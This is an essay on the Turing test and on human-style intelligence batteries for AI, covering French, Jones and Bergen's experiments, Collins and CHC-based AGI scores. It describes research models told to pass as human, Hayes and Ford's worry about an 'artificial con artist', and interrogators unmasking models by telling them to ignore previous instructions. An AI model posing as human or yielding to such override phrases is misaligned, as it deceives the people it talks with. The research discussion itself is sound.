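In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but objected that almost everything else intelligent would fail. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they watch a real gull and an inventor's machine on radar, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. Their test correctly excludes bullets and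 soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps gulls from other islands. French argued that passing Turing's game would similarly guarantee "not intelligence but culturally-oriented human intelligence", if any machine could pass it.

He then described how an interrogator could identify any machine that hadn't lived a human life. The day before the game, she asks some people from her own culture a set of questions and averages their answers. During the game she asks both players the same questions, and picks the player whose answers are closer to the average as the human.

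She might ask how plausible, on a scale from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers would say that Flugblogs is a terrible name for a cereal. It reminds them of "ugly", "thug" and "blob", though they may not notice. "Flugly" also reminds them of "ugly", but "snugly" and "cuddly" come to mind too, so it suits a bear. No one can look these words up, and programmers can't prepare for them because the supply of invented names is endless.

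French called such questions "subcognitive", because the answers depend on a network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. He also suggested measuring how long the players take to recognise a word. People recognise "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread", and a machine would have to reproduce thousands of these small differences in timing.

French argued that the rules can't forbid these questions as unfair, because nobody can separate them from fair ones. "Rate pens as weapons" and "rate dry leaves as hiding places" use everyday words and call for ordinary judgement, yet the answers depend on the same network of associations. So do opinions about jokes, advertising slogans and lines of poetry. A rule strict enough to exclude all of these would leave only questions like "What is the capital of France?" The body also affects the answers. Someone just like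 us but with eyes on her knees would have different associations with long trousers, bicycles and crowded hallways, and a patient interrogator could detect the difference.

French thought that intelligence requires some such network, because people draw analogies by noticing unexpected overlaps between ideas, but he denied that the network has to be human. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he called the game "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended that computers interact with people instead of imitating them.

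An alien talking to us by radio would fail the Turing test as soon as it had to rate made-up names for a teddy bear. It may have associations as rich as ours, including names that would sound ridiculous on its own planet, but they would lead it to give ratings that don't match ours. French seems clearly right about this, and his argument doesn't depend on how good machines become.

### Learning the answers from text

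French's other claim, that only something that had lived like us could answer the questions, has held up less well. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer with no body could answer them using statistics from a very large collection of text. If people associate "flug" with ugliness, for instance, the association comes partly from words they use in similar contexts, and a program can count those words. LLMs learn far subtler patterns from far more text. An interrogator today would also have to invent new names, because French's paper is probably in the training data.

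French's scoring rule is also easier for machines to satisfy than it looks. Suppose people's ratings of a name scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of σ, and the interrogator polls n people. A human player's rating will differ from the poll average by a mean squared distance of σ² + σ²/n, where the second term comes from the limited size of the poll. If a machine's rating is off from the true average by b, its mean squared distance is b² + σ²/n. The machine therefore tends to look more human than the human player whenever b is smaller than σ. It only has to be closer to the average than a typical person is, and a system trained on the writing of millions of people is well placed to do that.

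An interrogator could make the rule stricter by checking that a player's ratings are as idiosyncratic as a real person's. She would then catch machines for being too typical, which has even less to do with intelligence.

### An artificial con artist

Hayes and Ford objected to imitation as a goal for research. They argued that to win, a machine would have to conceal any ability that people lack and always be thinking about the impression it was making. In the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on Turing's game, one winning program was written to mistype words and correct them at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought that researchers who aimed to win would end up with "an artificial con artist", and that useful programs are often useful because they are unlike people.

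They also thought that the game was a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the interrogator fails to find a difference, but a cleverer interrogator or different questions might have revealed one. Partial success doesn't count either, since a player who seems human in nine remarks out of ten will usually lose because of the tenth. And if both players were people, one would still have to lose. In the Loebner competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed and informative paragraphs.

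The advice to abandon imitation now looks only partly right. Learning to predict text is a kind of imitation, and LLMs gain a wide range of abilities from it. But few customers want a system that passes for a person, and the tricks that would help it pass are still a distraction from making it more capable.

### GPT-4.5 plays a nineteen-year-old

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego have run the best-known recent versions of the Turing test. The earliest was *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), in which each interrogator talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. The best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) was a controlled repeat, in which GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and people in 67%.

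An interrogator who talks to only one partner can call everybody human. If she talks to both a person and a machine, she has to choose between them and can compare the machine with a real person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this three-party design. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version with an additional experiment.

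The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The students' average age was about 21, and the Prolific group's was about 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human the interrogator had to identify. The interrogator had five minutes and saw two chat windows side by side. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies so they wouldn't arrive suspiciously fast. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

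The machine was one of three LLMs or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying enough attention to catch a weak opponent. They told the LLMs to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background such as recent news. In some games they also told the LLM to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and gives very short replies.

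The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Persona | Students (%) | Prolific group (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | None | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17 | 25 | 21 |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass the 30% standard overall even without the persona, and ELIZA comes close with the Prolific group, which is a good reason not to use that standard. GPT-4.5 passes the 50% standard easily with the persona but fails it overall without the persona.

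A score of 73% is odd for a test in which success means that nobody can tell the difference, since guessing would give about 50%. The interrogators did, in a sense, tell the two players apart quite consistently, but they mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 evidently matched their idea of a person better than most of the real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the humans might have done equally well if they had also been told to act like an introverted teenager.

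### What the persona changed

An extra paragraph of instructions telling GPT-4.5 to play a teenager doubled its success rate, although its network, and so presumably its knowledge and reasoning ability, stayed the same. A large part of the score therefore depends on manner, and a low score is very weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence. GPT-4o, for example, can write computer programs but did no better than ELIZA.

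The experiment doesn't show which part of the manner helped. The slang and references to internet culture may have convinced people, or the short replies may have given the model fewer chances to sound like a chatbot. Researchers could find out by testing the slang and the short replies separately. Jones and Bergen recommend further work on which features of a prompt matter.

The interrogators' behaviour also suggests that they judged players largely by manner. They made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the other player's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some correct verdicts were based on a player's ignorance, as when an interrogator chose as human the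 player who didn't know something that "any AI should know".

Questions about human experience were among the least effective, which counts directly against French. They probably worked poorly because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the player to ignore its previous instructions. But they were amateurs who had only five minutes, and they hadn't polled anyone beforehand, so French's full procedure would be a harder test than the one GPT-4.5 passed.

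Jones and Bergen defend the test by arguing that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, since a machine at 50% has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the result was easy to achieve. Success does require considerable ability with language, as ELIZA couldn't have followed the persona instruction at all, but this doesn't show that the ability is general. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and adds that the models can appear human but are less good at working out for themselves how to do so.

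### More time and spoken conversation

Critics of the five-minute result often ask for longer games. Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human players was only just statistically significant. Even with 15 minutes, interrogators could not reliably tell either LLM from a person. In the five-minute games, the Prolific group had picked LLaMa 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped slightly against both, but the drops are small enough to be chance.

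Other studies have more mixed results. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten games of about seven minutes on WhatsApp in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Ten games is very few, and the choice of prompt could explain much of the difference. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly told real group discussions from LLM-generated ones 61% of the time, somewhat better than chance. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

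Speech is harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that judges accepted human speakers as human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The best rates for any system were 37.8% in English and 36.6% in Chinese. Although a spoken test checks imitation better, it is hardly a better test of intelligence, because a machine that sounds artificial may be as intelligent as one that doesn't.

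Nobody in these experiments talked to a machine for a day or had practised with feedback. Skilled interrogators with more time might well identify GPT-5 as a machine. But if they did so by noticing that its jokes were slightly odd, they would learn little about whether it can design a bridge.

### Davidson's interpreter

The philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote about interpretation from the 1960s onwards, gave a reason to think that the examiner needs some common ground with the system she is testing, even though shared culture has so far seemed a nuisance to her.

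Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know, without a dictionary or bilingual guide. She can observe which sentences they accept as true, and when. But whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what he believes, and she knows neither. In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl, which is a similar kind of boat. He may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch.

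Davidson argued that she can begin only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right, by her own standards, about what is in front of them. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If the speakers accept a sentence when it rains and reject it when it's dry, she can guess that the sentence means "it is raining". After enough guesses like this, she can start to recognise particular mistakes, because she can identify a mistake only if she and the speakers agree about much else. Davidson concluded that if we could find no way to interpret a creature as having largely consistent and true beliefs, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs or was saying anything.

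This is a strong claim about evidence. Davidson was also inclined to deny that there could be thoughts that no interpreter could ever make sense of. Thomas Nagel objected to this second claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand Maxwell's equations, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody else has thoughts about electromagnetism, and we may be in the same position relative to some more capable beings. Nagel's example is a good reason to reject the second claim. It leaves the claim about evidence mostly intact, since the people he imagined couldn't tell what physicists were thinking, though they could notice that the physicists' radios worked.

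The alien meets Davidson's condition. It proves the theorems that mathematicians send it and gives advice that two towns find useful, so it and the astronomers must agree about many things, though none of them concerns Shakespeare. The first messages would be the hard part, because the astronomers can't point at the rain. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language called Lincos for communicating with aliens. It begins with pulses that stand for numbers, uses them to teach "equals" and "greater than", and goes on to time and then to short scenes in which speakers set each other problems and approve or reject the answers. Lincos hasn't been tested with aliens, but it shows how two societies with no common history might start from mathematics. Davidson's argument therefore supports requiring a shared world, which is a much weaker requirement than a shared culture.

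LLMs raise the opposite problem, because they are too easy to interpret. They write fluent English, and much of what they write is true. When speakers agree with Davidson's interpreter that it is raining, their agreement is informative because the most likely explanation is that they have noticed the same rain. An LLM might agree with her only because it has learned what people say about rain. Davidson raised a similar worry about Turing's game in a 1990 essay. He thought an interpreter would need to see how a player's words connect with things in the world, which typed conversation alone doesn't reveal. An examiner can now check some of these connections by showing an LLM a photograph taken that morning and asking what is about to fall off the table. This tests understanding of the world without penalising anyone for having the wrong sense of humour.

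### Collins and the colour-blind

The sociologist Harry Collins ties language more closely to culture. He sees a language as the common property of a society, constantly changing as people use it. Someone becomes fluent by spending time among its speakers and picking up what they take for granted, what they find funny and when they would let a mistake pass. He long argued that computers would not become fluent until they could take part in society in this way. If he is right, a conversation full of cultural references is a reasonable test, because only a participant in the society could speak its language fluently.

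Collins first argued in 2004, and again in *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020), that a person can master the language of a field without practising it. He calls this interactional expertise. A manager of a physics project may have it, or a sports coach who never played at the top level.

To test the idea, Collins and his colleagues changed Turing's game so that all the players were people. The judge and one player belong to the same group, and the other player pretends to belong to it. *Walking the Talk*, a chapter of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, covers experiments on colour blindness, perfect pitch and gravitational waves. Judges with normal colour vision could not reliably pick out colour-blind players who pretended to have normal colour vision. Colour-blind judges usually caught people with normal colour vision who pretended to be colour-blind. Judges with perfect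 pitch could also catch players who only claimed to have it.

Collins explains the difference by how much each group has heard the other talk. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about red and green, while most other people have rarely heard colour-blind people discuss their lives. The same goes for perfect pitch, which few people have.

In the gravitational-wave experiment, Collins played the pretender himself. He isn't a physicist, but he had studied scientists in the field for about three decades. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine other gravitational-wave physicists compared their answers. Seven of the judges could not decide who was the real physicist, and two thought it was Collins. With only one pretender and nine judges, the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement. Other researchers have since found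 similar evidence with blind and sighted people describing how they cross a street.

The results with colour-blind players are a problem for French's view that even eyes in an unusual place would give somebody away. Talk evidently made up for the experience these players lacked, at least well enough to satisfy judges who asked their own questions. French could still predict that polled ratings or reaction times would reveal the colour-blind players.

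The failures in Collins's game are more relevant to the alien than the successes. A person with normal vision who can't pass as colour-blind is no less intelligent than one who can. She just hasn't spent much time with colour-blind people. The game measures familiarity with a group, and the alien fails to pass as human for the same reason. It could presumably learn to pass if it spent long enough talking with people, but an examiner who waited for that would be testing its knowledge of her culture long after it had built its bridge.

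LLMs are a more serious difficulty for Collins's thesis. They became fluent by training on what members of a society had written, without belonging to that society, yet undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human, over a fellow student, 69% of the time. Jones and Bergen note that the undergraduates could have drawn on common ground such as the latest slang or the best places for lunch on campus. They did identify the machines more often than the Prolific group did, but they were better with nearly every kind of question, so local knowledge may not be the reason.

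Collins has a partial answer. The researchers had to tell the models about recent news and the current psychology courses, because training had ended before either. A student learns such things by living in the society. An LLM's fluency may be more like a very detailed recording of a society than membership of it, and without new text it would slowly become outdated. That weakens the claim that fluency requires membership, but leaves a narrower claim that staying fluent requires it.

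One could test the narrower claim with a group whose talk is rarely written down, such as the staff of one boatyard. An LLM would play Collins's game against them first after reading whatever documents they have, and again after joining in their conversations for several weeks with a memory of what it heard. If it failed the first time and passed the second, Collins would be right that taking part matters, and the LLM would have shown that it can learn from others as a newcomer does.

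## Should machines be graded on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure?

Psychologists usually measure a person's intelligence with a battery of short tests rather than a conversation. The tests include defining words, repeating digits backwards and completing patterns, and the person's scores are compared with other people's. Two groups of AI researchers have proposed grading machines in much the same way. A machine wouldn't have to pass for a person, and the examiner would learn what it can and can't do. But psychologists chose these tests by studying people, so a battery built on them might still favour minds like ours.

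### How psychologists mapped human abilities

Most modern intelligence tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among people's test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed the general factor to explain why people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Later psychologists found that scores on some tests correlate more closely than a single factor would predict. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill that people build up through experience. His student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of such studies and arranged the abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow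 ones at the bottom.

To see how the method works, suppose a large group of adults takes tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, and so do number series and pattern puzzles, but tests from different pairs correlate at only 0.4. Two broad abilities, knowledge and reasoning, would explain this. If both tests in a pair depend equally on their broad ability, each correlates with it at √0.7, or about 0.84. Tests from different pairs should then correlate at 0.84 × ρ × 0.84, or about 0.7ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two broad abilities. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives ρ = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. People who are strong in one broad ability therefore tend to be strong in the other, and a psychologist can place a general factor above both.

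This calculation uses only the differences between people. If every adult had some ability equally, it couldn't correlate with anything, so it wouldn't appear on the map. For example, nearly everyone can remember where they had breakfast, so a psychologist would learn very little about healthy adults by testing that, but a machine might fail the test.

Scores on some tests also correlate for reasons that apply only to people. Vocabulary is a good indicator of wider ability in people partly because members of a society hear many of the same words, but some learn more of them. An LLM has read nearly every English word and the alien on the radio has heard none, so a vocabulary score doesn't indicate wider ability in either of them the way it does in a person.

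A factor need not correspond to any part of the mind. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes the general factor as a statistical regularity from a single capacity that causes the regularity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any such capacity, if each test drew on many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them. If Thomson was right, the factors partly reflect which processes human tests share. A machine might solve the same problems with processes that overlap in other ways.

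### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC theory to turn an informal definition into a numerical score. They define AGI as an AI that has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, a critic of Chen and colleagues' claim that general intelligence is already here. The score excludes physical skills and specialist job knowledge, and the authors don't claim that it predicts how much work a system could take over.

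The definition covers ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, and its last column shows the points that GPT-5 lacks.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, famous songs | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, writing an essay | 6 | 10 | 0 |
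| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Pattern puzzles, planning a trip | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Describing a photograph, solving a maze | 0 | 4 | 6 |
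| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a flash | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Many of the tasks have a pass mark. A system earns both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of a set of school word problems it hasn't memorised. It earns a point for adaptation if it makes fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. To test long-term storage, the examiner has to start a new session and switch off external tools, typically after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

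Few people would score 100. A system gets full marks on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, only if it does at least as well as the 90th percentile of people, so about nine in ten people would lose points there. The mathematics includes competition problems and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 describes somebody who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than having a degree. They use human scores to set some of the pass marks but don't report how any group of people did on the whole battery, so their totals have no human baseline.

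The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Later models may score higher than 57 points, especially if their developers have worked on the weak areas.

As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, the total is an arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. Excellent mathematics can therefore make up for a missing memory. This fits badly with Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for long-term storage. Neither figure describes GPT-5 very well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

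### What it costs to know no human culture

Suppose the alien could do everything on the list except the parts that depend on human culture. Hendrycks and colleagues don't calculate a score for such a system, but their tables give the numbers needed to do so. The alien would lose two points for culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture, and two for history, leaving 96. If it knew no social science, it would lose two more, leaving 94. It might keep those two points, because a system needs top marks in only two of five subjects, and an alien that trades could know a lot of economics. If it had never learned English and took the reading and writing tests in English, it would lose up to ten more points, leaving as few as 84.

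That is still far above GPT-5's score, so cultural knowledge has a small weight in the total. But only a score of 100 signifies AGI. On a strict reading, the alien could prove theorems and design bridges and still not qualify, because it couldn't complete the first line of "White Christmas". The definition therefore requires some knowledge of human culture. The stated reason for including general knowledge is that most well-educated people have it or that it is important enough for most of them to have come across it. That is a good reason if the aim is to test whether a system matches an educated adult, but it doesn't explain why a system without the knowledge would be less generally intelligent.

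The alien could lose many more than 16 points, because tests of other abilities also draw on English and popular culture. One fluency test involves listing words that rhyme with "tone". A hearing test involves judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and some of the questions about long films are on *Star Wars* and *Wicked*. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that those for culture centre on the United States.

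A professor in Osaka who spoke no English would lose the same ten points for reading and writing, and nobody would conclude that she was less intelligent than a colleague in Boston. The obvious remedy is to translate the battery and replace the American songs with Japanese ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting it to other languages and cultures. An examiner who could check the answers could even ask the alien about the history of its own planet. The knowledge points would then require a system to have learned from some society, which is much closer to requiring cultural learning than to requiring human culture.

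### Where GPT-5 lost its points

Working memory, long-term storage, retrieval and speed account for 29 of GPT-5's 43 missing points (6 + 10 + 6 + 7). Hendrycks and colleagues don't give this total, but they call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. All four abilities concern how a mind handles information more than what it knows, so one would expect the design of the human brain to influence these parts of a test battery most. It is useful to apply Bakshi's criterion here and ask whether a system without the feature would fail across a substantial class of tasks.

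Long-term storage clearly meets this criterion. Anybody who advises the two towns on their water dispute has to remember in June what the towns agreed in March. It is less clear that a system must store things in any particular way. Developers often give an LLM a very long text to work from, such as all the earlier correspondence, or let it search for what it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long texts take a lot of computation to process and can overload the system's attention, and that relying on them fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated information. If they are right, a system that relies on workarounds will do badly at such tasks, and an examiner can test this by setting some. If the system did as well as a person for several months, the only thing it would clearly lack is a human way of remembering.

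Four of the six missing retrieval points are for avoiding hallucination, which means stating invented facts as if they were true. To earn them, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, without looking anything up. The questions draw on human culture, but any mind that acts on its beliefs needs to tell knowledge from guesswork. The other two points are for fluency, such as naming objects quickly or sketching as many designs as possible in a minute.

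Speed is harder to defend as a requirement. The alien would fail the reaction-time tests however fast it thought, because its radio signals take too long to arrive. An LLM's reaction time likewise depends on its computers and network connection, so faster equipment would raise its score even if it could solve no more problems than before. Speed does matter for some tasks, such as driving. An examiner could set each deadline by what the task requires rather than by human reaction times.

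GPT-5 got both points for working memory with text. The six working-memory points it lost all involve sounds, pictures or video, so the losses may be due more to its perception than to its memory. By the same tables, a deaf adult who could do everything else would lose at least 12 points, ten for auditory processing and two for working memory with sounds. Deaf people have general intelligence, so hearing can't be a requirement for it.

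By this count, 14 of the 29 points, those for storage and hallucination, are for abilities that almost any general intelligence would need. The other 15 have more to do with human senses and reflexes. Someone could reasonably move a few points between the groups. For example, one of the missing working-memory points may be for remembering where things are in a building, which a robot would need to do even without a human brain.

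### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a second battery. They thought earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', didn't cover all of human cognition and lacked a solid comparison with people. They took their list of abilities from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind.

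Eight of their ten "faculties" are basic: perception, generating outputs (such as speech or mouse movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a system in three stages:

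1. Give it a wide range of tasks that target each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, the developers of the system should not have seen them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school. They should have the same instructions and the same tools as the system.
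3. Work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

Burnell and colleagues emphasise what a system can do and deliberately leave open how it does it. They note that the short-term and long-term memory psychologists usually distinguish are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI. They would test only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, so an alien with a single memory system could do very well. They also leave speed off their list of faculties, because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want to find out whether a system has the same underlying abilities as people, and they worry about systems that solve tasks by compensating for a weakness.

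Even so, the framework includes some human features. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting under memory and describe it as the ability to remove information that is wrong, outdated or irrelevant. The alien keeps everything, so it would fail if the examiner checked whether the old information was gone, but pass if she checked only whether it had stopped acting on it. The second check tests performance, which is what the framework is supposed to measure. Attention raises a similar question. Burnell and colleagues say it is critical for a system with limited resources, but a system that could examine a whole scene at once in full detail would have less need to choose where to look.

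They expect problems of this kind. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI systems will probably have abilities people lack, such as seeing with lasers. They also say a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently.

The framework doesn't set a pass mark for AGI, but it includes some example profiles. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A rough calculation shows that most people also fall below the median on at least one faculty. Suppose a person's score on each faculty is G + E, where G is shared by all ten faculties and E is specific to each. If G and all the E's vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero, any two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is realistic for people.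 A person beats the median on a faculty when E is greater than −G. To beat it on all ten, −G must be smaller than all ten E's. These eleven numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the chance that −G is the smallest is one in eleven, and about 91% of people would be below the median on at least one faculty.

Matching the median person on every faculty is thus much harder than matching a typical person's overall ability. The profile helps find a system's weak points, but a weak point doesn't by itself show that the system is below human level.

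The result also depends on which people are in the sample. A system could draft contracts better than most adults but worse than nearly every lawyer. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers usually hire specialists rather than people picked at random. An earlier Google DeepMind framework compared systems with skilled people, and called a system "competent" AGI if it beat half of them and "expert" AGI if it beat 90%.

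The two batteries also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off tools such as internet search for many of their tests, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools that come with it. Krakauer compares testing a model without its usual tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. But if the system can use a search engine, a memory test might measure only how well the system searches. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to each test's designers, though they insist that the people compared with the system should have the same tools.

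Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for imaginary systems. They say good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also say many existing tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

### Do models' abilities go together as people's do?

If the categories of human ability also apply to machines, machines' scores should group in the same way as people's. For instance, a model that is unusually good at one kind of mathematics should be good at other kinds too. Researchers can check this by analyzing models' benchmark scores the way they analyze people's test scores.

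*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 LLMs on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They still preferred to call what the models had general "achievement", because it resembled crystallised ability in people and they found little evidence of fluid ability.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people.

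Much of that 90% comes from progress over time. If a psychologist tested children aged four to twelve as one group, their vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all be correlated, because older children are better at all three. Similarly, newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%.

Even the 77% may not reflect a shared ability. Krakauer warns that the models aren't independent, because companies train them on overlapping text and improve them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues add that Ilić and Gignac and a second team found that models' abilities were closely related to the amount of computation used to train them. The general factor among LLMs may therefore largely measure how much data and computing power each company could afford.

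Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four of the benchmarks, leaving out science. The main component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. He suggests that models became more specialised as companies began to train some of them to reason at length. But four models are far too few to establish this, and he calls the last result descriptive because he couldn't test it against chance. Alternatively, once nearly every model scores above 90% on a benchmark, most of the remaining differences may be noise, which would lower its correlations with other benchmarks even if the models hadn't become more specialised.

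When Krakauer removes the main component, competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic correlates with programming at 0.53. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability, following the CHC theory of human abilities. If Krakauer's grouping holds up in a larger sample, mathematics may not be a single ability in LLMs, and the examiner should report the two kinds separately.

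Krakauer also concludes that the models' abilities trade off against one another, because most of the other remaining correlations are negative. This evidence is weaker than it looks. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With k benchmarks of similar spread, the remaining correlations must average about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's average was −0.24, and the subtraction alone would produce about that figure even if improving a model's programming never made its general knowledge worse.

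All five benchmarks consist of written problems with answers that are easy to mark. None of them tests whether a model remembers last week's conversation. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, a combination that is almost unknown among healthy people. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against assuming that a machine with high scores on some tests has the other abilities that a person with those scores would have.

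### Can a human test measure a machine?

In 2025 Tom Sühr and colleagues argued that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They noted that psychologists calibrate tests of intelligence and personality on particular human populations. Without similar evidence about machines, in their view, nobody knows what such a test measures in an LLM, and it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of a human-like trait. They called for new tests made for AI systems, which could still draw on psychologists' methods for validating tests.

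The pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set for the Stroop task illustrates the problem. In this task, people see the names of colours in coloured ink and have to say the colour of the ink. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading it. A system earns a point for naming things quickly if such mismatches slow it down by less than 90 milliseconds. A machine that took ten seconds over every word would pass, provided that the mismatched words took no longer than the others. The delay indicates how well a person controls an automatic habit of reading, but a machine may not have that habit.

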